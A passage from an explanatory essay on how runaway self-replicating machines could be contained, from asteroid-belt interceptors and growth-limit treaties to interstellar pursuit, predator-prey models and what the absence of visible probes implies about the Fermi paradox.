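The defenders may also be slow to start. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, today's economy can't switch to rapid growth at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. In those six years, a rogue system that doubled annually would grow 64-fold while the defenders' electricity generation grew fourfold. A thousandfold lead in electricity would shrink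 to about sixtyfold before the defenders reached full speed.

### Active shields

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "active shields", automated systems that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. When Bostrom asked a mailing list in August 1997 whether anyone had studied the idea, the researcher Anders Sandberg replied that he thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, a reply quoted in Bostrom's *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997). Immune systems do fairly well against natural replicators, though they use a lot of energy. An animal can live with a minor infection, but a shield in the belt would need to be more thorough, because ten surviving factories can start the outbreak again.

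Other critics worried more about the shield itself. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that a shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that he also objected to Freitas's version. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal" and proposed a "superswarm" instead, which he admitted was insane in its own way. Marlow thought the surest way to survive was to colonise other worlds immediately, but that would do little good against replicators that can also travel between worlds.

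The main dispute is whether a shield has to replicate. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that defenders will still need self-replicating machines to fight malevolent ones. According to *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, this is because a defence that couldn't replicate would fail against increasingly sophisticated attackers.

Freitas prefers defenders that can't replicate, and argues that they have three advantages while the hostile machines are still multiplying. People can build and position them in advance. They can concentrate on attacking, while the hostile machines have to both copy and defend themselves. And wrecking a complicated machine generally takes fewer resources than building one. Once the hostile machines stop copying and start destroying, only the advantage of advance preparation remains in full.

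In the asteroid belt, the choice between the two kinds of defence depends largely on how early telescopes detect the runaway system. Stopping it at 10^12 kilograms would take 83 million tons of interceptors. If astronomers spotted it ten years earlier, at 10^9 kilograms, 83,000 tons would be enough, and a few ordinary factories could build them in advance. If it had grown to 10^15 kilograms, the defenders would need 83 billion tons and would probably have to let their own machines multiply.

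Using self-replicating hunters against the rogue machines would bring back the original danger, because the defenders would be hurriedly releasing a second replicator designed to dismantle industrial equipment. The hunters might also fail to eliminate the rogues. The standard predator-prey equations, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* applies to replicators, can produce repeating cycles like those of the lynx and the snowshoe hare, in which the hunters die off when rogues become scarce and the surviving rogues then recover. Defenders could avoid this by supplying the hunters from outside, but they would then have to make sure the hunters stopped when the work was done.

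The same book argues that a ban on molecular nanotechnology research would mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. This is in some tension with the moratorium Freitas had proposed four years earlier. His proposal allowed research on countermeasures, but nobody could fully test a shield without a replicator of the banned kind.

### Striking too early or too late

An early strike takes few resources, since one interceptor could probably wreck a 100-ton seed. But whoever orders it has very little evidence that the system is a runaway. If a company has a licence for 40 factories, nobody can tell from a distance whether its system will exceed that limit until it builds the 41st.

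Let p be the probability that a growing system is a runaway, c the cost of destroying it now, and H the harm done by destroying a harmless one, including any war that follows. Suppose that the truth will be clear after k more doublings, and that the cost of a strike doubles each time the system does. Waiting is then better if

p × c × 2^k < c + (1 − p) × H.

If H is a thousand times c and there is a 1 percent chance that the system is a runaway, waiting is worthwhile for up to 16 doublings. With a 50 percent chance, it is still worthwhile for up to nine. If the defenders don't care about the harm they might do to others, so that H is zero, the limit falls to six doublings at a 1 percent chance and less than one at 50 percent.

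This is an argument for waiting, provided that a late strike can still succeed. If the defenders have a fixed stock of interceptors, they can't stop a system that has grown past a certain size. They have to decide whether to strike before it gets that big, however little they know by then.

Governments have started a war because of a mistaken suspicion of this kind. *Prospects for Security Transformation*, a paper from the University of Maryland, notes that when the United States attacked it, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and was not actively trying to acquire them, though it may have hoped to. The precedent is limited, according to the paper, because Iraq was the only country the UN had formally denied the right to have such weapons. A universal cap on replicators would put every factory owner in a similar legal position. Violations would be easier to define, but governments would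 also have more occasions to attack on suspicion.

Rivals may also attack a system that they know obeys its owners perfectly, to avoid being outgrown. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adds that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically. Forethought is unsure whether a modest lead on Earth would be enough to claim nearly all of the solar system. A commenter on the paper thinks that even a small nation with a good head start in AI could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Rivals who believed this would have a reason to attack or impose such an embargo.

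*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the same problem in a race to superintelligence. One of its three outcomes is a major war, which begins when the countries that are behind attack the leader while they still can. They are more likely to see that their chance is running out if the leader's progress is predictable or easy to observe. Growth in a solar system full of self-replicating factories would be both, because the factories would double on schedule and infrared telescopes could see them. Secrecy might not be safer, though. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues that uncertainty about an opponent's strength could make countries more cautious, but could also tempt them to strike first.

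### Inspection and growth limits

Inspection would help mainly by letting defenders find out sooner what they are dealing with. If inspectors can examine a factory's program and count its copies within one doubling time, defenders will have at most twice as many copies to destroy as if they had struck without inspecting, and they will need to destroy them only if the factory turns out to be a runaway. Heat provides a cross-check, because it has to escape even if the owner buries the machinery. A thousand 100-ton factories that double in a year should give off about 300 megawatts. If a site radiates twice that, it is either wasting energy or building something its owners haven't declared.

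Growth limits would address the fear of being outgrown better than inspection, which does nothing to reduce that fear and may make it worse by showing a country exactly how far behind it is. Forethought notes that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. If everyone agreed to double no faster than once every five years, nobody would fall further behind, and factories that complied would take 50 years to grow a thousandfold, instead of the ten years it would take if they doubled every year. Any site that doubled in a year would also stand out from the others.

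But a slow limit makes a hidden violation more dangerous. If everyone else keeps to the five-year rule while a secret system that starts at a thousandth of their size doubles every year, the secret system catches up in 12.5 years. It would never catch up if the others also doubled every year. The agreement would therefore need either a stock of interceptors ready in advance or a clause releasing everyone from the limit once inspectors found a breach. That clause would be risky too, because a false alarm could start the race that the limit was meant to prevent.

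Countries might not accept the limit. Binder argues that stopping an industrial explosion entirely would be very hard, because any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years. A five-year limit is less strict than a complete halt, but a country that could grow 32-fold in five years would still have to settle for doubling. The physicist Mark Gubrud thought agreements that combine arms control, verification and collective security could preserve stability. But they would require unprecedented cooperation, and would be prone to collapse if nations kept threatening one another with force.

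The interceptors could themselves be a threat, because a fleet that can dismantle ten million rogue factories can dismantle a rival country's lawful ones just as easily. The countries that sign the agreement would therefore have to control the fleet jointly or each keep one of their own.

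## Whether a runaway system could be stopped between the stars

Within one solar system, interceptors can reach a runaway factory in months or years. If even one probe leaves for another star, defenders have to catch it on the way or deal with whatever it builds there.

### Catching a probe in flight

Suppose a probe leaves at speed v and interceptors follow T years later at a higher speed u, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The interceptors draw level after

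uvT / (u − v) light-years.

If the probe travels at 0.5 times the speed of light and the interceptors leave ten years later at 0.6 times the speed of light, they catch it 30 light-years from home, 60 years after it left. Even at almost the speed of light, the interceptors would have to travel about 10 light-years to catch this probe, and about 990 light-years to catch one travelling at 0.99 times the speed of light.

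The formula assumes that the probe doesn't stop. If it stops at a star 10 light-years away, it arrives after 20 years and the interceptors arrive 6.7 years later. By then, a factory that doubled every year would have become about 100 factories. Freitas's 1980 probe, which needed 500 years to reproduce, would hardly have started its first copy. Pursuers can leave much later if the replicator is slow.

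A very small object could destroy a probe between the stars if it struck fast enough. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a hypothetical probe sturdy enough to survive a grenade blast. In the paper's example, interceptors close on the probe at about 14 percent of light speed, at which a one-microgram grain of dust hits with more energy than the grenade.

A probe would be hard to stop between the stars because defenders would not know where to aim. If a probe changed its sideways speed by 1 metre per second soon after launch, it would be 1.9 million kilometres off course 60 years later. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe packs itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre for the voyage. A dust cloud thick enough to hit it anywhere within that distance of its original course would weigh more than 100 billion tons. Interceptors could carry telescopes and steer,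 but a small object with its engine off would be hard to detect. For similar reasons, Wiley assumes that probes can attack one another only at stars.

A group that wanted to escape could also send many probes in different directions. Armstrong and Sandberg think a dominant civilisation could not catch them all, and that a fast enough probe might be out of reach before anyone worked out which way it had gone. Each probe would need its own interceptor, and at the speeds in the example, launching a kilogram of interceptor takes about 60 percent more energy than launching a kilogram of probe.

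### How much warning a neighbour gets

People at the destination don't have to chase anything. Light from a launch D light-years away takes D years to reach them and the probe takes D/v years, so their warning time is

D(1/v − 1) years.

The table compares this with the pursuit distance at four speeds. It assumes that interceptors leave ten years late and travel at almost the speed of light, and that the neighbour's industry doubles every year.

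| Speed of probe | Distance needed to catch it | Warning of a launch 10 light-years away | Growth of the neighbour's industry in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 light-years | 90 years | Limited only by materials |
| 0.5 | 10 light-years | 10 years | About 1,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 40 light-years | 2.5 years | Nearly sixfold |
| 0.99 | 990 light-years | 37 days | 7 percent |

Slow probes give the longest warning, so they are easy to prepare for if somebody sees them leave. But their launches are also the easiest to miss, because they can take far less energy. A 35-ton probe launched at half the speed of light carries nearly as much energy as humanity uses in a year, so its launch might be conspicuous. A probe that weighs less than a kilogram and travels at a tenth of light speed needs only about two days' output from a large power station.

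Defenders who missed the launch might still see the probe brake. If it slowed down from half the speed of light at one Earth gravity, light from its exhaust would start reaching them about five months before the probe arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg think that braking would produce a recognisable pattern of radiation only briefly, and that a careful builder could probably hide it.

Replicators that stop to copy themselves spread more slowly than they fly. Wiley estimates that ships travelling at a tenth of light speed, with a few decades at each star to build the next generation, would advance at about a twentieth of light speed. A warning sent at light speed from the frontier could reach a star system 1,000 light-years ahead 19,000 years before the replicators did. Most of the Galaxy would have plenty of time, and the immediate danger would be to star systems close to the release.

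A fleet that flew straight outwards at a tenth of light speed could also overtake this frontier. If it left 1,000 years after the release, it would catch up at 100 light-years. But the outermost 10 light-years of the occupied region would then contain about 4,500 stars, and the fleet would have to stop the machines at nearly all of them from launching again. No single star system could easily send that many hunters, so self-replicating hunters look attractive.

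### Predators that arise by accident

In the best-known models of self-replicating hunters, the hunters arise by mutation rather than being built to police other machines. In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some copies of a self-replicating probe would mutate into predators and consume the others for materials. In an extended version of the argument, a food web of probes stops exploring and stays in one region of the Galaxy.

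Wiley objects that the predators couldn't catch their prey. Unlike animals on Earth, which rest, probes at the frontier move away from a common starting point at top speed almost all the time. The probes have to stop to reproduce, but so do the predators. A predator that reproduced less often could gain on the probes ahead of it, but only in one direction. If the mutation that produced it happened east of the home star, the western frontier would reach the edge of the Galaxy before any predator caught up.

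In Wiley's grid simulations, the predators still leave a "shadow", a region beyond them that the original probes never reach. To enclose the whole expansion, predators would have to arise from many separate mutations on all sides of the home star, which Wiley thinks is unlikely if engineers make copying reliable.

In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) agree that predators with the same top speed as the probes would struggle to catch the frontier. They also repeat Wiley's point that probes that stay in explored systems are exposed to predators. Predators can therefore reduce the number of probes in those systems while the frontier keeps advancing.

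A simulation of self-replicating probes suggests a problem for anyone trying to clear a region of them, although it did not include machines that hunt the probes. Probes no faster than Voyager 1 explored 200,000 stars in about 5 to 10 million years, compared with roughly 10 billion years for a single probe that could not replicate. The last few stars took disproportionately long because the probes' simple rules for choosing targets interfered with one another, even though every probe always knew where the others were going. Real hunters would have outdated information, and the probes could spread again from a single star that the hunters reached too late.

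### What the predator-prey equations predict

The simplest mathematical treatment uses the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. Let x be the number of ordinary probes and y the number of predators. Then

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here α is the rate at which prey multiply and β measures how efficiently predators kill them. Predators multiply at a rate set by δ when they find prey, and break down at rate γ. Both populations stay constant if x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Otherwise they cycle like the lynx and the hare.

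Forgan's 2019 paper applied predator-prey equations to a network of 500 stars, with both predator and prey probes able to travel between them. The results depended on how the populations grew at each star and how freely they moved. Large numbers of prey survived in many of the stable outcomes. Predators that clear one star can't stop new prey arriving from another.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object to the assumption that predators eat only other probes. A fox can't live on grass, but a mutant probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They therefore add a term Ay for predators built from raw materials, and a term Bx for ordinary probes that turn into predators:

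dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

If A is greater than γ, the predators can multiply without prey. They eventually become so numerous that the original probes die out, and their numbers then keep growing exponentially. In the paper's example, they multiply roughly as fast as the original probes would without mutation. The result hardly depends on B, because a single mutation is enough.

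Chen and colleagues also examine the case where A is zero, so that predators depend entirely on their prey. The populations then cycle or settle at constant levels. The prey population can remain large if the predators break down easily. In one example with very unreliable predators, about 47,600 prey survive alongside two predators.

### What would change for purpose-built hunters

Police hunters that can build copies only from captured probes stop multiplying when they run out of targets, but they may leave survivors. If they can also mine raw materials, they can destroy those survivors, but they may replace one runaway population with another. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping a probe's ability to recognise its own kind separate from its ability to gather materials, so that any mutant predator isn't restricted to consuming its ancestors and the total number of probes keeps growing. A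 designer of police would want the opposite, making a hunter's ability to reproduce depend as much as possible on the presence of a target.

A third option is to supply hunters from outside and not let them replicate at all. In the simplest equations, y is then whatever number the defenders maintain, and the rogue population shrinks whenever

y > α/β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, as in Chen and colleagues' examples, the threshold is two hunters. Four hunters would reduce a million rogue probes to less than one in about 14 units of time. In the model, the hunters don't die off as their targets become scarce, so the cycle never starts.

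That result is unrealistic for large numbers of probes. The four hunters would have to destroy about 1.26 million probes, including newly built copies, in the first unit of time, because in the equations each hunter's kills rise in proportion to the number of targets. Freitas's formula, in which every kill takes a fixed time, is more realistic for a large outbreak and requires a force in proportion to the outbreak's size. When targets are scarce, the equations underestimate the hunters' chances in a system that no new probes reach, because they allow a population to recover from a tiny fraction of a probe, when in reality it would be extinct.

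Designed hunters could also start in better places. A mutant starts wherever the mistake happened, but defenders could plan the enclosure that Wiley finds so unlikely for mutants by stationing hunters on every side of a dangerous system before anything goes wrong. However, the prey may also be designed. Wiley questions the assumption that prey would be defenceless, and Chen and colleagues mention probes that evade or fight their enemies. Whether hunters could defeat such probes depends more on weapons than on population equations.

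### Attack and defence across light-years

According to Forethought, if space were defence-dominant, each star or galaxy could govern itself without much fear that a neighbour would conquer it. JordanStone expects offence to dominate in the long run, but acknowledges that most people they have discussed this with disagree.

JordanStone argues that destruction has always been easier than construction. Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. JordanStone expects that, at the limit of technology, some weapon will defeat every defence, with vacuum decay as the extreme case. A self-replicating probe could study a star system's defences and redesign itself until it had a weapon that worked. JordanStone accepts that defenders of a star system may have the advantage at first, perhaps until its inhabitants can use all of their star's energy.

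The nuclear example shows that destroying a country can be easy, but not that capturing one is. A replicator that wants a system's raw materials has to land there with its equipment intact. By Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, a fission-powered probe would need a launch mass of about 31 tons to bring 30 grams to rest from half the speed of light, a ratio of about a million to one. A weapon doesn't need to slow down, and one kilogram at that speed carries as much energy as three million tons of TNT. Attackers who only want to destroy therefore have a big advantage over those who want to settle.

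Both sides can also redesign their machines. The defenders can study the probe and, unless it surprises them, use the industry of a whole star system to respond. JordanStone's argument is much stronger if the defenders don't know they are under attack.

In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden argues that defence has the advantage. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small spot, and the target can avoid the attack by moving unpredictably. Finnveden is not very confident, but puts the chance that offence dominates below 50 percent.

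How well a laser attack works depends on how fast the target can move. An attacker 10 light-years away sees where a habitat was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the habitat changes its speed by 1 metre per second during that time, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 630,000 kilometres. A beam with the full power of the Sun, spread over that whole circle, would deliver about 300 megawatts per square metre, more than 200,000 times the strength of sunlight at Earth, and would destroy the habitat anywhere in the circle.

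If the habitat can change its speed by 1 kilometre per second, the circle is a thousand times wider and the beam a million times weaker. The beam would then deliver 300 watts per square metre, less than a quarter of the intensity of sunlight. Small, mobile machines could therefore survive an attack that would sterilise a planet, since planets can't dodge. A star-powered attacker is very dangerous to anything large or slow, as JordanStone expects, but Finnveden's defence works for things that can move quickly.

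Rogue replicators in the form of small mobile factories would be hard to destroy from another star, for the same reason that a probe is hard to hit in flight. To be sure of clearing the star system, defenders would have to travel there, slow down and search it.

### Settling every system first

The alternative to retaking systems is to occupy them before any runaway does. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a dominant civilisation that wanted to prevent escapes would do best to send "police probes" ahead of everyone else. The probes could leave the systems otherwise unused and stay hidden unless somebody did something forbidden.

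"Eternity in Six Hours" calculates how quickly self-replicating machines could begin spreading to other galaxies. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun as new solar collectors, which send energy back to speed up the mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector in the right orbit, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. The resulting swarm captures a third of the Sun's output. In the most energy-intensive of the paper's main scenarios, about six hours of this power is enough to launch 30-gram replicators at 80 percent of light speed towards all 760 million galaxies within reach at that speed.

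Settling one galaxy would take much less. On the same assumptions, less than two seconds of the swarm's output would be enough to launch two of these replicators at a tenth of light speed towards each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. The last would arrive after about 750,000 years.

The figures depend heavily on the 30-gram replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg base on acorns and bacteria rather than any known design. With the 500-ton replicator they take as an upper limit, the six hours of power becomes 11,400 years. Launches to the Milky Way's stars would still take only about nine months of power, but fission rockets for those launches would need roughly a thousand times as much uranium as Mercury contains. If Marinko is right about how hard it is to make chips and furnaces from asteroid rock, the 30-gram machine is a very optimistic basis for a defence plan.

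Sending probes directly to their targets would also give errors and changes in values much less time to build up. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations to be enough to reach nearly every star, compared with thousands for probes that hop between neighbouring stars. If all the police probes came straight from home, they would not need the ability to launch probes of their own, so a fault in one of them could stay in one star system.

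Even after a rogue had left, police could protect some stars by reaching them first, without having to find it on the way. If the rogue travels at 0.5 times the speed of light and police leave ten years later at 0.6, the pursuit formula shows that the rogue reaches any star within 30 light-years first and police are first to stars beyond that. The rogue could therefore take at most about 450 systems. At a star 60 light-years out, police would have ten years to prepare. If the speeds were 0.99 and 0.999 instead, the boundary would be 1,100 light-years away, with some 22 million stars inside it.

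The police also have to be strong enough when the rogue arrives. A launch from 10 light-years away at half the speed of light would give them ten years' warning. In that time, a dormant 100-ton guard that doubled its mass every year after waking could grow to about 100,000 tons, which should be enough to deal with a 100-ton seed. If the probe traveled at 0.99 of the speed of light, the warning would be so short that the guard would reach only 107 tons. Small dormant guards could therefore protect the Galaxy from slow replicators, but fast ones would require a large permanent force in every system.

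Such a programme might also provoke the expansion it was meant to control. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that each civilisation's reasonable defensive measures would look like an attack to the others. Even if they all preferred an empty universe, none could be sure the rest would hold back, and occupying everything first would take very few of their resources. JordanStone wants to ban interstellar travel until a safe system of government exists, and thinks humanity should probably then spread that system as fast as possible.

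### When defence protects the runaway

If defenders have an advantage, so does a runaway system once it is established. Forethought warns that the rest of the universe might be unable to stop a rogue civilisation from creating enormous suffering behind its own defences. In another comment on JordanStone's essay, Aviel Parrack says he used to think that a defence-dominant universe would make strong government in space unnecessary, because peaceful civilisations could always protect themselves. He now thinks it may be needed anyway, because nobody could defeat a horrific civilisation either.

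The rogue's safety would depend on the size of the defender's advantage and the number of neighbours willing to act together. Suppose that capturing a system takes 1,000 times the force needed to hold it. The nearest 1,000 systems lie within about 39 light-years, so if each could deliver as much force as the rogue had, together they could defeat it. But news would take up to 39 years to reach them, and fleets travelling at half the speed of light would need up to 78 more. By then, a factory that doubled every year would have had time to use up its own system. The neighbours would also have to solve the volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather leave the fighting to the others.

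The same calculation can favor the replicators. If they hold 450 systems and the defenders have only a hundredfold advantage, the replicators can send forces from all their systems at once and overwhelm the guards one system at a time. Guards along the boundary would need to reinforce one another and know years in advance where the attack was coming.

With a large enough advantage, though, the defenders may not have to remove the replicators. If the surrounding systems are occupied and well defended, machines confined to 450 systems will run out of new material. The loss would be terrible for anyone who lived there, but those systems are a tiny part of the Galaxy.

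Confinement would not stop the suffering that Forethought fears, and it would be useless against a rogue that could trigger vacuum decay. Preventing either requires someone inside the system before it goes wrong, so Forethought wants a nightwatchman there from the start.

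## What the absence of visible replicators shows

If runaway replicators are so hard to stop between the stars, any older civilisations should have had the same trouble, and some of their machines could have reached us by now. Nobody has found any. This may be because containment works, or because there were never any older civilisations to build them.

### How many probes Wiley expects

Wiley estimates how many self-replicating probes should be in the solar system today by multiplying four quantities, assuming each mission leaves one probe at every star it reaches.

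| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Societies that have ever arisen in the Galaxy, including colonies | 10^5 | 10^10 |
| Share of them that launch self-replicating probes | 0.1 | 1 |
| Missions per society that launches | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the Galaxy that each mission reaches | 0.01 | 1 |
| Probes in our solar system | 10^2 | 10^11 |

The number of societies matters most and is the hardest to defend. It accounts for five of the nine orders of magnitude between the two answers. Published guesses at the number of intelligent species run from 300 to 10 billion. Wiley ignores guesses below 10,000, because few authors go that low, and multiplies by ten to allow for colonies. If the calculation started from 300 species, the low answer would fall from 100 probes to three. If we are the first technological species in the Galaxy, the answer is zero, which is outside Wiley's range.

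Restraint affects the second row, the share of societies that launch probes. Wiley thinks at least a tenth would, because they could probably build the probes within a few centuries of developing advanced technology, and the probes would carry on even if their makers died out. Restraint alone would bring the expected number below one only if fewer than one society in 1,000 launched probes, using the low end of the other figures, or fewer than one in 100 billion, using the high end.

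The calculation also omits how long a probe lasts. Ellery estimates that small impacts would destroy or bury equipment on the Moon's surface in 40 to 80 million years on average. If probes stayed recognisable for 100 million years and their arrivals were spread evenly over 10 billion years, only 1 percent would still be recognisable today. Wiley's range would then run from one probe to a billion.

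### How little anyone has searched

Wiley's preferred explanation that still allows for aliens in our Galaxy is Freitas's argument that probes may already be here and that people overestimate how easy they are to notice. Wiley doubts that millions of probes could go unnoticed, but a few easily could.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, work out how much confidence an unsuccessful search should give. Suppose that a region is equally likely to contain a probe or not, and that people have searched a fraction s of it closely enough to find one. If they find nothing, the probability that the region is empty is

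1 / (2 − s).

For probes 1 to 10 metres across, the paper puts s at 0.7 or more for the Earth, at most 0.5 for the Moon, at most 0.1 for Mars and at most 0.001 for the asteroid belt. The formula then gives a probability of at least 77 percent for the Earth, at most 67 percent for the Moon and at most 53 percent for Mars. For the asteroid belt, the probability rises from 50 percent to at most 50.03 percent.

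Coverage has improved since 2011, but mostly on the Moon. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) lists the resolution of spacecraft maps of each body. Lunar images show details half a metre across. The global map of Mars resolves only 100 metres, and the map of Ceres, the best-mapped body in the asteroid belt, resolves about 400 metres. The solar panels for one of Ellery's lunar factories would cover a square 100 metres on a side, or about one pixel of the Mars map.

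Ellery considers the lunar images good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface, but Vidal and colleagues, including Ellery, write that nobody has yet searched them systematically. Software has picked out the Apollo 15 lander as an anomaly, so a search is feasible, though it could miss a probe that looks like a boulder of the same size.

The Moon might also preserve chemical evidence. Ellery expects visiting replicators to have built nuclear reactors there, fuelled by lunar thorium. The reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, but measuring these ratios would require sensitive instruments on the ground. On asteroids, an efficient factory would leave hardly any waste, and its by-products would be clays and other minerals that also form naturally.

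Near the Earth, human satellites and debris make it hard to spot alien probes. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this interference in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* by looking inside the Earth's shadow, where satellites can't reflect sunlight. They found flashes that match no catalogued object, but would need follow-up observations to identify them. The method can only detect objects that produce their own light, so it would miss a dead probe. Astronomers have also looked for flashes on photographic plates taken before the first satellite was launched, but they still dispute whether those flashes were real objects or flaws in the plates.

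An unbounded replicator would be much easier to notice than a few small, quiet probes. If one had doubled freely in our solar system, it would have used up the asteroid belt, which is still there. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared satellites found no Dyson spheres around other stars, although dust can look similar. We therefore have very strong evidence against unbounded replicators in our solar system, but only weak evidence against a few small, quiet probes.

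### Comparing the explanations

The table compares six explanations by how well they predict an untouched solar system and a sky with no visible expansion.

| Explanation | How strongly it predicts what we see | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| No other civilisations nearby | Very strongly | At least one step towards technology is extremely rare |
| Universal restraint | Very strongly, if nobody breaks the rule | Every capable society refuses, for as long as it lasts |
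| Policing | Strongly | The police arrived first and stay out of sight |
| Quiet, limited replication | Strongly | Every builder's limits hold |
| Probes not yet arrived | Weakly, unless launches are rare or recent | Nobody launched early enough to reach us |
| Berserkers | Moderately | They destroy civilisations but have not noticed ours |

Limited replication requires less than the universal restraint that Sagan and Newman expected, because societies may launch as many probes as they like as long as the probes eventually stop copying themselves. Ivliev's highest forecast is a billion sites. If these were spread over 100 billion stars, the solar system would have only a 1 percent chance of having one, so finding no probe here is very weak evidence against quiet expansion.

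If self-replicating probes had been launched, they would probably have arrived by now. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes as slow as Voyager could reach every star in the Galaxy within 2 billion years. If a civilisation is equally likely to have launched such probes at any time in the past 5 billion years, there is a 40 percent chance that they are still on their way. With ten civilisations, the chance that none has finished is about one in 10,000. Probes spreading at a twentieth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in 2 million years, so even a single civilisation's probes would still be on their way only if it had launched them within that time, which is improbable.

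Probes might also die out on the way. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, suggests that their survival follows Lotka's law, a pattern first found in how many papers scientists publish. If the share that survives n threats falls as 1/n², a hundred threats leave one probe in 10,000. But the survivors can copy themselves, and 14 doublings would more than replace the losses. To stop the probes from spreading, the threats would have to destroy nearly all the copies at once or keep destroying them faster than they multiply. Forgan's simulations suggest that mutant probes that prey on others wouldn't reliably do this.

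Brin's "deadly probes" scenario is now usually called the berserker hypothesis, after the killer machines in Fred Saberhagen's novels. It would fit the silence, because the probes destroy civilisations soon after detecting them. But we have survived for about 90 years since people began sending strong radio signals into space. A berserker that detected them from 30 light-years away and came at half the speed of light would be arriving about now. Our survival is evidence against fast berserkers monitoring for radio signals at the nearest 450 or so stars. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in 2013 that even slowly replicating berserkers would very probably have found and destroyed us already.

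The idea that someone polices replicators is difficult to test if the police hide. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu distinguish small probes, which a better search could find, from aliens who deliberately conceal themselves, whom no search could rule out. They also mention calculations suggesting that the control needed to keep everyone hidden would break down across a galaxy. A reader of Centauri Dreams imagines a more violent police force, sent by a civilisation that decides every replicator will eventually become a berserker. Its carefully built machines destroy the replicators and their makers. Runaway systems would then stay small, but any civilisation that built a harmless probe would have reason to fear the police.

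### When silence supports restraint

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that containment works, meaning that something reliably stops capable civilisations from filling the Galaxy with unbounded replicators. Let c be the probability that the Galaxy has had other capable civilisations. If it has, and containment fails, assume a 99 percent chance that we would see the result. In every other case we see nothing. Once we have looked and seen nothing, the probability that containment works is

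1 / (2 − 0.99c).

Suppose containment has a 50 percent probability of working before we consider the silence, meaning the absence of visible replicators, and let c be the probability that other civilisations have existed in the galaxy. If c is 1, the silence raises the probability that containment works to 99 percent. If c is one half, the probability rises to 66 percent, and if c is one tenth, only to 53 percent. If c is zero, the galaxy would be silent whether or not containment works, so the probability stays at 50 percent. Silence also makes other civilisations less likely. If c starts at one half, it falls to 34 percent.

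Containment in this example covers anything that prevents runaway replication, such as norms, policing, or the inability to make computer chips on an asteroid. If those three are equally likely at the start, and c is one half, the probability that norms are what prevents runaway replication rises only from 17 to 22 percent.

The probability that other civilisations exist is extremely uncertain. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) how single best guesses hide this uncertainty. Suppose a star must pass nine steps to produce a civilisation, each with a one-in-ten chance. We should then expect 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10^44. Now suppose the chance of passing each step is equally likely to be anything from zero to 0.2. The average is still 100 civilisations, but the chance of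 an empty galaxy is 21 percent, because a few very difficult steps can prevent any civilisation from arising.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found, before counting the silence as evidence, roughly even odds that we are alone in the Galaxy, using ranges they considered realistic. Uncertainty about how often life begins contributes a great deal to this result. When they included the silence, the probability was between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on how they modelled the silence. Their starting estimate corresponds to a c of about one half, so in the example above the silence would be modest evidence for containment and weak evidence for norms.

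### Observers who arise before the expansion

Even this may be too generous, because a planet that replicators had already consumed would have no observers. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and three colleagues, models this selection effect. Its "grabby" civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. A civilisation like ours must therefore appear before the expansion reaches its region.

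The model tries to explain why humanity seems early. If intelligent life has to get through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear long after today, on planets around stars that last for trillions of years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early date because they take the space where later species would have evolved, so a species like ours has to evolve before they arrive. By the paper's estimate, they already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

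We don't see replicators because they spread so fast. If a civilisation 100 million light-years away expands at 90 percent of the speed of light, the first light from its expansion reaches us only 11 million years before its replicators do. Few species would arise during that interval, so nearly all species would see no replicators in the sky.

If that is right, the 99 percent chance of seeing a failure in the example above is far too high for observers like us. As that chance approaches zero, seeing no replicators stops being evidence for containment, whatever the value of c. Someone could reply that we would be less likely to exist if containment usually failed, so our existence is evidence that it works. Philosophers disagree about whether to count such evidence. Ellery also notes that critics have challenged the theory of hard evolutionary steps, which the model needs to explain our early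 date.

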